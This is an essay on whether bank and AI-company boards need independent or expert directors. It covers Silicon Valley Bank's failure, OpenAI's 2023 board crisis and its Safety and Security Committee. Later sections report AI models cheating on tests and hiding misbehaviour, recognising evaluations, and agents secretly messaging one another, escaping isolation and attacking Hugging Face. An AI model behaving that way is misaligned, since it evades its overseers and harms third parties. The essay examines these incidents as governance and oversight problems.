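Raising capital can hurt existing shareholders even when it makes a bank safer. Suppose a bank owes its lenders 100, and its assets will be worth either 120 or 80 with equal probability. If the assets are worth 120, the shareholders keep 20. If they are worth 80, the lenders recover only 80 and the shareholders get nothing. On average, the shareholders get 10 and the lenders get 90.

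Now suppose the bank sells new shares for 10 and keeps the money in cash, so that its assets will be worth 130 or 90. The lenders can now expect 95, and the shares are worth 15 in total. The new investors paid 10, so they must receive shares worth 10, which leaves the old shareholders with 5. Half of what the new investors paid has in effect gone to the lenders, at the old shareholders' expense.

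In the three days around the announcement of a share sale, the firms' share prices fell by about 2% relative to the world market, while the cost of insuring their debt against default fell by about 0.04 percentage points. The shares of firms that raised more capital did no better afterwards. These firms were less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis, though this result is only weakly significant.

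Most of this study measures shareholders' returns. Directors who have their bank sell shares at a very low price to stay solvent have probably overseen risk well, but their decision would count as a failure when measured by returns. An earlier draft of *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* also reports that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after large losses if their boards were more independent, which doesn't look like passive oversight.

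The explanation is not conclusive. The firms that sold shares were often the ones in trouble, so taking them out of the sample also removes many of the cases that could have shown a link. Firms with more independent boards also took larger write-downs of bad assets, which the researchers accept could reflect either worse losses or quicker admission of them.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, found a similar pattern among large banks from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more "shareholder-friendly" boards, conventionally considered better governed, generally had worse returns. They write that either the conventional view is wrong or these banks had taken risks that the market rewarded until the risks went bad. They find some support for the second explanation, because the banks with the highest returns in 2006 lost the most in the crisis.

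Their published article, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), adds that banks with such boards were no less risky beforehand. In slides on the research, Stulz (2012) goes further, reporting that these banks were closer to default in 2006. This seems to conflict with the finding by Erkens and colleagues that outside directors made no difference to risk, but Beltratti and Stulz measured something different, using a broad index of board practices.

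Stulz sees no theoretical reason why better-governed banks should take less risk. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and governments have often covered the rest of a bank's losses, so a board acting in shareholders' interests may accept risks that taxpayers would refuse. Directors' experience and independence from management do not remove this conflict between shareholders and taxpayers.

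### What regulators adopted

In the years after Walker's review, Britain, the European Union and the United States all wrote experience into their rules, without dropping independence:

| | UK Corporate Governance Code (2010) | EU Capital Requirements Directive, CRD IV (2013) | US Federal Reserve's Regulation YY (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Listed companies, on a "comply or explain" basis | Banks and many investment firms | Large bank holding companies |
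| Knowledge | The board needs a balance of "skills, experience, independence and knowledge of the company" | The board as a whole must understand the bank's activities and main risks | One risk committee member must have managed risk at a large, complex firm |
| Independence | At least half the board, not counting the chair, at larger companies | Every member must act with "independence of mind" | The risk committee's chair must be formally independent |
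| Time | Appointment letters state the time expected | Significant banks' directors may hold only a few other board seats | No set minimum |
| Risk officer | No specific rule | Supervisory directors must approve the removal of the head of risk | At the largest firms, reports to both the risk committee and the chief executive |

Like Walker, the British code treats both knowledge and independence as necessary for a board, but it kept the usual independence criteria. Article 91 of the EU directive comes closest to Walker's ranking of experience above formal independence, because it requires competence and independence of mind by law and leaves formal independence largely to national rules and guidelines. Stock exchange rules still require American listed banks to have a majority of independent directors, so an experienced risk specialist usually has to fit into a mostly independent board.

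The UK and the EU have since revised these rules. The UK's 2024 code still asks for a combination of skills, experience and knowledge, and expects half the board to be independent. The EU revised Article 91 in a 2024 directive, CRD VI, which member states had to apply from January 2026. The directive makes banks primarily responsible for checking that their directors are suitable, and extends checks to senior staff such as the head of risk.

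In 2018 the US Congress raised the asset threshold at which a holding company must have a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion. In March 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required majority-independent boards at the banks it supervises with $10 billion or more in assets.

### What Silicon Valley Bank's managers told the board

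Silicon Valley Bank was subject to the American rules when it failed in March 2023. It served mainly technology and life science companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as they deposited money they had raised from investors. It put most of these deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss and wanted to raise new capital.

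The share sales that Erkens and colleagues studied had reassured lenders on average, but this one helped frighten depositors, most of whose money was uninsured. They withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

Every director except the chief executive counted as independent. Walker had warned about such boards, because a chief executive who is the only insider, or nearly the only one, can control what the other directors hear.

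The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure concludes that the full board "did not receive adequate information from management about risks". Much of the trouble developed where the directors could have missed it:

- **From 2017.** The bank exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off for years.
- **April 2022.** Managers dealt with one such breach by changing their model's assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, instead of reducing the risk.
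- **From July 2022.** The bank repeatedly failed its internal tests of whether it could survive a sudden loss of funds. Managers arranged more funding, though slowly, and also made the tests' assumptions less strict.
- **November 2022.** Managers' updates to the board properly highlighted the funding problems for the first time.

Much like the word "interruptions" at the chemical company, the April change made a warning disappear, and a director would have needed both knowledge of the model and some suspicion to notice.

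The directors were told about some of the problems, however. On 31 May 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco sent them its *SVBFG and SVB Governance and Risk Management Target Supervisory Letter* (2022), which gave the results of an examination of the board's effectiveness and the bank's risk management. Supervisors told the bank that its risk management programme was "not effective". The Federal Reserve found that the board often treated such criticism as a compliance exercise and put short-term profits ahead of managing risk. One director told supervisors that controls always lag growth. The board had also set the risk limits that gave it so little warning.

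Lack of experience may explain some of this. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes the board and the risk managers as lacking the experience and capabilities needed at a firm that had grown to over $200 billion in assets. GARP (2023), an association of risk professionals, quotes the finding that the board "lacked large bank experience". Bankers have long known that a bank that borrows short-term and invests long-term loses money when interest rates rise. Someone who had managed this risk at a large bank would probably have asked why a breach had disappeared while the bank still held the same securities.

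The channels that should have informed the board independently of the chief executive were weak too. The bank had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. In May 2022, supervisors criticised its internal auditors for giving the audit committee too little information to do its job, according to the letter quoted in Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review*. Better-qualified directors would still have had to work harder than they should to find out what was happening.

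The Federal Reserve was the main supervisor of the bank's holding company, so it was also judging its own failure and had a reason to stress the board's part. But it also criticized itself. Its supervisors could demand any document they wanted, but still rated the bank's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, as "Strong" in May 2021. Until that year, the examiners had come mostly from groups that dealt with smaller banks. Supervisors are fully independent of management, so their mistakes suggest that independence and access achieve little without knowledge of what to look for.

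Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that supervisors were assertive enough, but about governance, compliance processes and minor risks rather than the risks that caused the bank to fail. If so, the bank might have failed even if its board had satisfied every governance criticism. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also emphasises business decisions. As interest rates rose, the bank removed its hedges, contracts that would have limited its losses.

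American supervisors now put less weight on a single bad governance grade. In August 2022 they graded the bank's holding company as deficient in governance and controls but satisfactory in capital and liquidity. A large holding company with those grades can still count as "well managed" under changes the Federal Reserve adopted in November 2025.

### When veterans make the same mistake

Silicon Valley Bank failed because of a familiar risk, the kind that experience helps with most. Many of the losses in 2008, however, came from complicated mortgage securities that experienced bankers had designed, bought and recommended to one another. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. If these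 directors were serving shareholders well, they may have understood the risks and wanted them.

By contrast, Hau and Thum (2009) found in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* that, among the largest German banks, those whose supervisory boards had less financial competence tended to lose more. Many of these banks were state-owned and had politicians on their boards, so the German result may differ because the boards had so little financial competence to begin with. Adding a banker to a board that has none could be much more useful than adding a sixth to a board that has five.

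Experienced directors can also learn the wrong lesson from the last crisis. Beltratti and Stulz found that banks with more deposits did better in 2007–08, when banks that relied on short-term money-market borrowing got into trouble. A director who remembered that crisis might have found Silicon Valley Bank's large deposit base reassuring. Supervisors made a similar mistake because they treated the deposits as stable funding under one of their standard measures.

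Walker wanted some non-executives from outside finance, who could disturb a "comfortable group-think" between executives and the directors who knew the industry. But he also expected a majority of non-executives to have relevant financial experience. He was an industry veteran and was advising Morgan Stanley at the time, according to the summary of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* on Harvard Law School's governance forum.

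### How would anyone verify independence of mind?

Walker ranks a director who has both experience and independence of mind above one who has less experience and may be independent only on paper, and hardly anyone would choose the second. A bank's nominating committee usually has a harder choice, between an experienced candidate who may be too close to the industry and a less experienced one who may be more willing to object. The ranking doesn't settle that choice, because nobody knows in advance how either candidate will behave.

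A regulator can check a director's formal independence by looking at employment records, accounts and family ties. Walker proposed that retired senior figures from similar firms help the British regulator interview candidates for bank boards who lacked recent industry experience. These interviewers could judge whether a candidate understood the business, but would find it much harder to tell whether she would oppose a chief executive she had come to like. As industry veterans, they might also recognise good judgement most easily in people who thought as they did.

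Directors can also challenge management just for show. A board that knows its supervisor reads the minutes can make sure they record plenty of questions, including ones nobody expected to change the decision. Singapore's experience with long-serving directors suggests that a board's explanation may be worth little when the board itself certifies that an experienced colleague is independent in spirit.

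The American risk committee rule partly avoids the problem. It requires a formally independent chair and at least one member with relevant experience, both of which outsiders can verify, and it doesn't require one person to have both qualities. A bank could therefore give a former executive a seat on the committee without claiming that he is independent. The committee would still have to find out whether its expert will speak up. An interviewer could ask him to describe a time he voted against a chief executive, but the minutes that would confirm his answer belong to another company.

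## Why is frontier AI research unusually costly for outside directors to understand?

A bank that wants a director who understands interest rate risk can choose from people who have managed it for decades. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can't recruit this way because nobody has managed anything quite like their newest models. Their outside directors also have few independent ways to check what management tells them.

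Duchin and colleagues ranked firms by how many analysts follow them, how accurate the analysts' earnings forecasts are and how much those forecasts differ from one another. Specialist AI developers have too short a record of public earnings to be ranked this way, but similar questions apply to their technology.

### Few analysts, poor forecasts and wide disagreement

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to find out how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the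 equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for just over eleven weeks.

That is about 140 working days on one question. At the 30 to 36 days a year that Walker proposed for some bank directors, one person would need about four years to repeat METR's study. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, so more financial analysts will probably follow the company. But analysts mostly forecast revenue, which can be high even when a model is dangerous.

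Forecasters have recently been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about METR's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

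Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on real work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do there. He adds that the gap is growing.

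Forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones are decades apart:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AI that beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, with the middle half between 2039 and 2065 |
| The same experts | AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Median 2030 (2028 for people with strong forecasting records, 2037 for the public) |
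| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Naam criticises | AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers | Mid-2027, if progress continues at 75% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario |
| OpenAI | AI that could fully automate AI research | Within about 18 months of September 2026 |

Different milestones account for part of the spread. The 2050 date also assumes that most of the experts will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, which they gave an 80% chance. But the medians for eight-hour software tasks still differ by nine years. Members of the AI Futures Project also disagree, and one gives the programmer-replacing AI only a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030, even if development goes as fast as technically feasible.

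Frontier AI research is hard to assess even for directors with expertise in it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) calls his forecast of automated AI research "extremely uncertain" and thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years. He also quotes OpenAI's prediction of 18 months. A range that wide is of little help to a committee that must decide how soon stronger safeguards have to be ready.

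### Nobody can read a model's workings

Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing rules for what it should do in each situation. They then test it to see how it behaves. They can't yet predict from those numbers alone what it will do in an unfamiliar case, whereas the chemical company's engineers could at least take the pilot reactor apart.

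Developers therefore rely heavily on watching what a model does and reading its "chain of thought", the working notes it writes before it answers. METR (2026) had access to these notes when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR concluded from its own tests and from incidents OpenAI shared that the model tended to cheat on tasks and conceal misbehaviour.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this, partly because OpenAI avoids training the model on the content of its notes. Such training could teach a model to write innocent-looking notes without changing its behaviour. If a developer started training on notes, its managers might truthfully tell the board that worrying notes had become rarer. A director would have to know how the company trains its models to suspect a problem.

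### Test results that depend on the scoring

METR's usual measure of GPT-5.6 Sol was its time horizon at 50% success. The result depended on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
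| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the test can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

A board paper that reported only the 11.3-hour figure would be accurate and follow METR's standard method, but, like the chemical company's "interruptions", it would give directors no reason to ask what had happened during the tests. An industry expert might know to ask how the testers had treated cheating, but even with all three figures she would still have to judge what they meant.

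Tests also become useless quickly. Stanford HAI (2026), a research institute, finds that models reach top scores within months on tests designed to stay difficult for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure at the time. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A risk committee that asked for the same score every quarter would soon be comparing results from different tests.

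### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a reactor, which runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, an AI model might behave better during a test if it can tell the test from ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes about the environment in which METR was testing it. A good test result could therefore mean that a model is safe, or only that it behaves safely when it recognises a test.

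In frontier AI research, a fall in incidents can be a reason for concern, whereas a director used to factories or banks would normally welcome it. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that tests before release cannot settle whether they have, since that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

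The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR published its evaluation on 26 June 2026, so by then OpenAI's directors could have learned about them without relying on a management summary.

### Three models between board meetings

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. A board that meets four or five times a year would have met perhaps once or twice in that period. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an auditor's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

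A director of a frontier AI company could be in the same position as a director whose chemical company replaces its process before he has learned it. The knowledge she could carry over from one model to the next would be mostly about people, such as which team runs the safety tests and how candidly its head reports the results.

### Secrecy and use before release

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

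A director can ask for the full version of what is redacted for the public. But secrecy leaves her with few outsiders who could tell her if management's account is incomplete. For example, forecastingaifutures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had to estimate the scores of Anthropic's models by eye from a published chart.

A company's own documents can differ in how much doubt they express. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds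 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Directors who read only the public version would have had less reason to ask about the threshold.

Developers also use new models internally before they sell them. The Indian Express attributes much of Anthropic's speed-up to unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. If a board examines a model only when management asks to launch it, employees may already have used it for months without any customer or journalist having seen it.

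### Research done by AI agents

At most companies, someone on staff did the research and could explain it to a director, but this is becoming less true at AI developers. Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

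In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviewed the work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people saw about 50.

The system ranked those 50 cases as the most urgent, so they may well have been the right ones. But the employees who report to the board also depend on a filter, and they can't describe a problem it missed. To test the filter, a director would need to have someone read a random sample of the other 99,950.

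### What the insiders don't know either

Some of these causes create information asymmetry, as when Anthropic's executives can read evidence that METR had to leave out but outsiders cannot. Others create uncertainty, because nobody can fully interpret the model. Both problems can affect the same document. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

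Insiders have misjudged their own firm's evidence before. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees estimated in an informal October poll that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence.

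Researchers also disagree about what such figures would mean if they were right. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a rise in staff productivity about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough.

Harris and Raviv's model helps show how shared ignorance changes the case for insiders. In the earlier illustration, insiders knew a quantity with a variance of 9, informed outsiders knew one with a variance of 1, and the insiders' bias cost the firm 4. Suppose the insiders now understand only part of their quantity, accounting for 2 of the 9 units of variance, and nobody understands the rest.

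| Expected loss of profit | Insiders decide | Informed outsiders decide | Uninformed outsiders decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders know the whole quantity | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Insiders know a small part and nobody knows the rest | 12 | 9 | 10 |

The outsiders' losses stay the same because they never knew the quantity. The insiders lose most of their advantage but keep their bias, so the firm does better with outsiders, even ones who have not studied it. The figures are invented and are based on the assumption that the two groups share no information, but they show why adding executives to an AI company's board would not help with questions that its researchers cannot answer, such as how a model will behave in an untested situation.

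Insiders still know how unsure they are. OpenAI's researchers would understand that 11.3 hours was one of three possible answers, while a director might mistake it for a direct measurement, like a reactor's temperature. A board can reduce this gap with little effort by asking for the range, the alternative scoring methods and the names of staff who disagree.

### The case that AI is less opaque than it seems

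Outsiders know more about frontier AI than about the chemical company's reactor. Developers publish "system cards", long documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety test results. In its card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.7 times as fast, fairly close to METR's later figure. Academics and nonprofits also publish a lot of research, and anyone can pay to use most released models, whereas outsiders can't try out the chemical company's pilot plant.

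Careful outsiders can also reach much the same conclusions as insiders. thezvi did not find METR's results surprising, and cites a calculation from Anthropic's published automation figures that points to a similar pace. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing such measurements. Outside evaluators provide further evidence, and developers are beginning to give some of them deeper access.

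These sources are most useful for general trends and released models, but a risk committee also has to ask about models that have just finished training. OpenAI did not use its review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation to change the conclusions, but it had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

AI tools could reduce the time directors need. A director could ask a model to explain a system card, compare it with the last one and list any figures that disappeared. This would have helped with the risk-limit breach at Silicon Valley Bank that vanished after managers changed an assumption. But models are weaker at judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A director might also have to choose between her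 own company's model, whose safety she is supposed to be checking, and a rival's, which she could not show confidential papers.

### Banks and drug companies

Most of a bank's risks are familiar, and its supervisors don't have to negotiate for access, though Silicon Valley Bank still failed. AI developers usually give outside evaluators access through private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence what the evaluators examine and publish. The closest banking parallel to frontier AI may be the mortgage securities of 2008, which their designers also misjudged.

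Drug research resembles AI research in that a company may not know exactly why its drug works. Its directors can still rely on trials that compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, and regulators examine the results before the company can sell the drug. Trials often take years, which gives directors time to learn what to ask.

What patients know about a drug trial can also affect its results, because they may report feeling better if they know they took the real drug. Researchers solve this by not telling patients which pill they received. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that AI testers cannot yet reliably keep a model from knowing it is being tested.

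## How have AI companies' boards balanced independence and knowledge?

A board that can't rely on test results depends even more on what executives tell it. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

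OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Three of the six were insiders: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. The outsiders and Sutskever voted against Altman.

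### What Toner says the board was not told

Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* summarises a 2024 interview with Toner. She said that Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT. She also said that he had claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI without disclosing that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

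Toner has kept to this account. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said that she learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter and that the board did not get the information it needed to do its job. In November 2026 The Verge asked her whether she would vote the same way again. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she answered "of course" and added that we are in a bad position if our hopes depend on one person being trustworthy.

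Checking these complaints takes different kinds of knowledge. A director could have found out who owned the fund without understanding AI, because ownership is legally recorded. But she would have needed help from someone who worked with a safety process to find out that a description of it was wrong.

That help came from insiders. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (Zeff, 2024) reports Toner's account that two executives came to the board in October 2023 and said they couldn't trust Altman. *OpenAI #16* (thezvi), which discusses a *New Yorker* article, reports that Sutskever had also collected seventy pages of internal messages and sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

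In October 2025, Sutskever testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, had brought against the company. He said he had waited to propose Altman's removal until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He also conceded that much of what he reported was second-hand, largely from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

Sutskever's testimony suggests that executives other than the CEO may stay silent while the board is friendly to their boss, a drawback that the friendly-board model leaves out.

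### The company's reply

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal, answered Toner in *The Economist* in 2024. They wrote that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. If so, Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention. But management made that judgement, and the board had no chance to disagree until the product was public.

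The new board also had the law firm WilmerHale review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The Decoder reports Toner and McCauley's objection that OpenAI has not shared the report itself inside or outside the company.

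The summary does not settle whether Altman told the directors enough. Even if he told them too little, his conduct might not have required dismissal. Without the full report, outsiders can't check what the lawyers found on each of Toner's claims.

### A vote that did not last

Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. The directors had given the staff almost no explanation for firing Altman.

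The outside directors were independent enough to dismiss a famous chief executive, which few boards would do. But they misjudged how employees would react, and predicting that also takes firm-specific knowledge. Although the directors had the legal right to replace him, the company was worth little without its employees, who supported him.

The episode doesn't show whether Altman withheld information because he feared being overruled, as the model predicts, or because he didn't think the directors needed it. Most accounts of what he told them come from people on one side of the dispute.

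### What the restructuring changed

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The Fletcher School reports that the Foundation owns about a quarter of the company's stock. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that lets it remove directors and gives it the sole power to appoint them.

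The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's recapitalization on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records California's agreement with the nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announces Delaware's. The conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors had to be people who were not also directors of the company.

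The conditions also give the Foundation a right of access to the company's models, research and staff, and require the company to supply, at no charge, the personnel and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs.

The Foundation oversees risk mainly through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members and it could only make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that August and became chair in September, when Altman left. Under the 2025 terms, the committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings.

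This arrangement gives Kolter some of the advantages of both kinds of director. He hears what the company's board hears but owes no duty to its shareholders. However, the executives know that he can stop their product, so they cannot confide in him as safely as they could in an adviser.

### What the committee has stopped, and what it may have missed

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that it had twice formally requested model delays, and that its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions. He said management had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calls this encouraging, but notes that the public knows little about when or why the committee acted.

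The testimony is some of the best evidence that a board with technical knowledge can slow an AI company down. It also weakens a criticism that Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, made at the time of the restructuring. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

But two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's models caused serious harm without being released. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 700 agents took part. Not For Private Gain gives this sequence of events, based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures:

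- From 12 May, agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised board. A team noticed some of this in May but did not understand what it meant.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
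- The agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

The monitors that read the models' working notes were not running on these tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If the phrase "not required" reached directors, it could have reassured them much as the word "interruptions" reassured directors at the chemical company.

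The committee formally oversees both the development and the release of models. A release has a date and requires a decision, so the committee has an obvious time to ask questions. But testing goes on every day, and the committee can intervene only if somebody tells it that something is wrong. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired any staff to help them oversee the company.

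California sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports OpenAI's reply that it has investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards, and that it has been singled out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

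OpenAI did delay another model that September because of safety concerns, and paused its testing and training. Toner called this a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI has not made clear whether the committee asked for it.

### A researcher and two bankers

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its committee on 9 September 2026. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

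Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both organisations, but the OpenAI Foundation specifies that he is a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The footnote refers to him by his government title, senior technical adviser, so the recusal seems to cover his government work and not his work for OpenAI.

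Christiano is close to the kind of former executive Walker wanted on bank boards. He worked at OpenAI but left about five years ago, long enough to pass the American exchanges' three-year employment test. Most of what he knew about OpenAI's projects in 2021 is now out of date. His knowledge of alignment and model evaluation is more current, although the recusal removes one way of keeping it up to date.

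Christiano's independence of mind is easier to judge than most directors' because he published his disagreements on the day he joined. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

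That statement makes it harder for him to accept a decision he thinks is dangerous without objecting. It may also make executives more careful about what they tell him. Two months after he joined the organisation's board, California quoted his warning about loss of control word for word in its complaint against the organisation.

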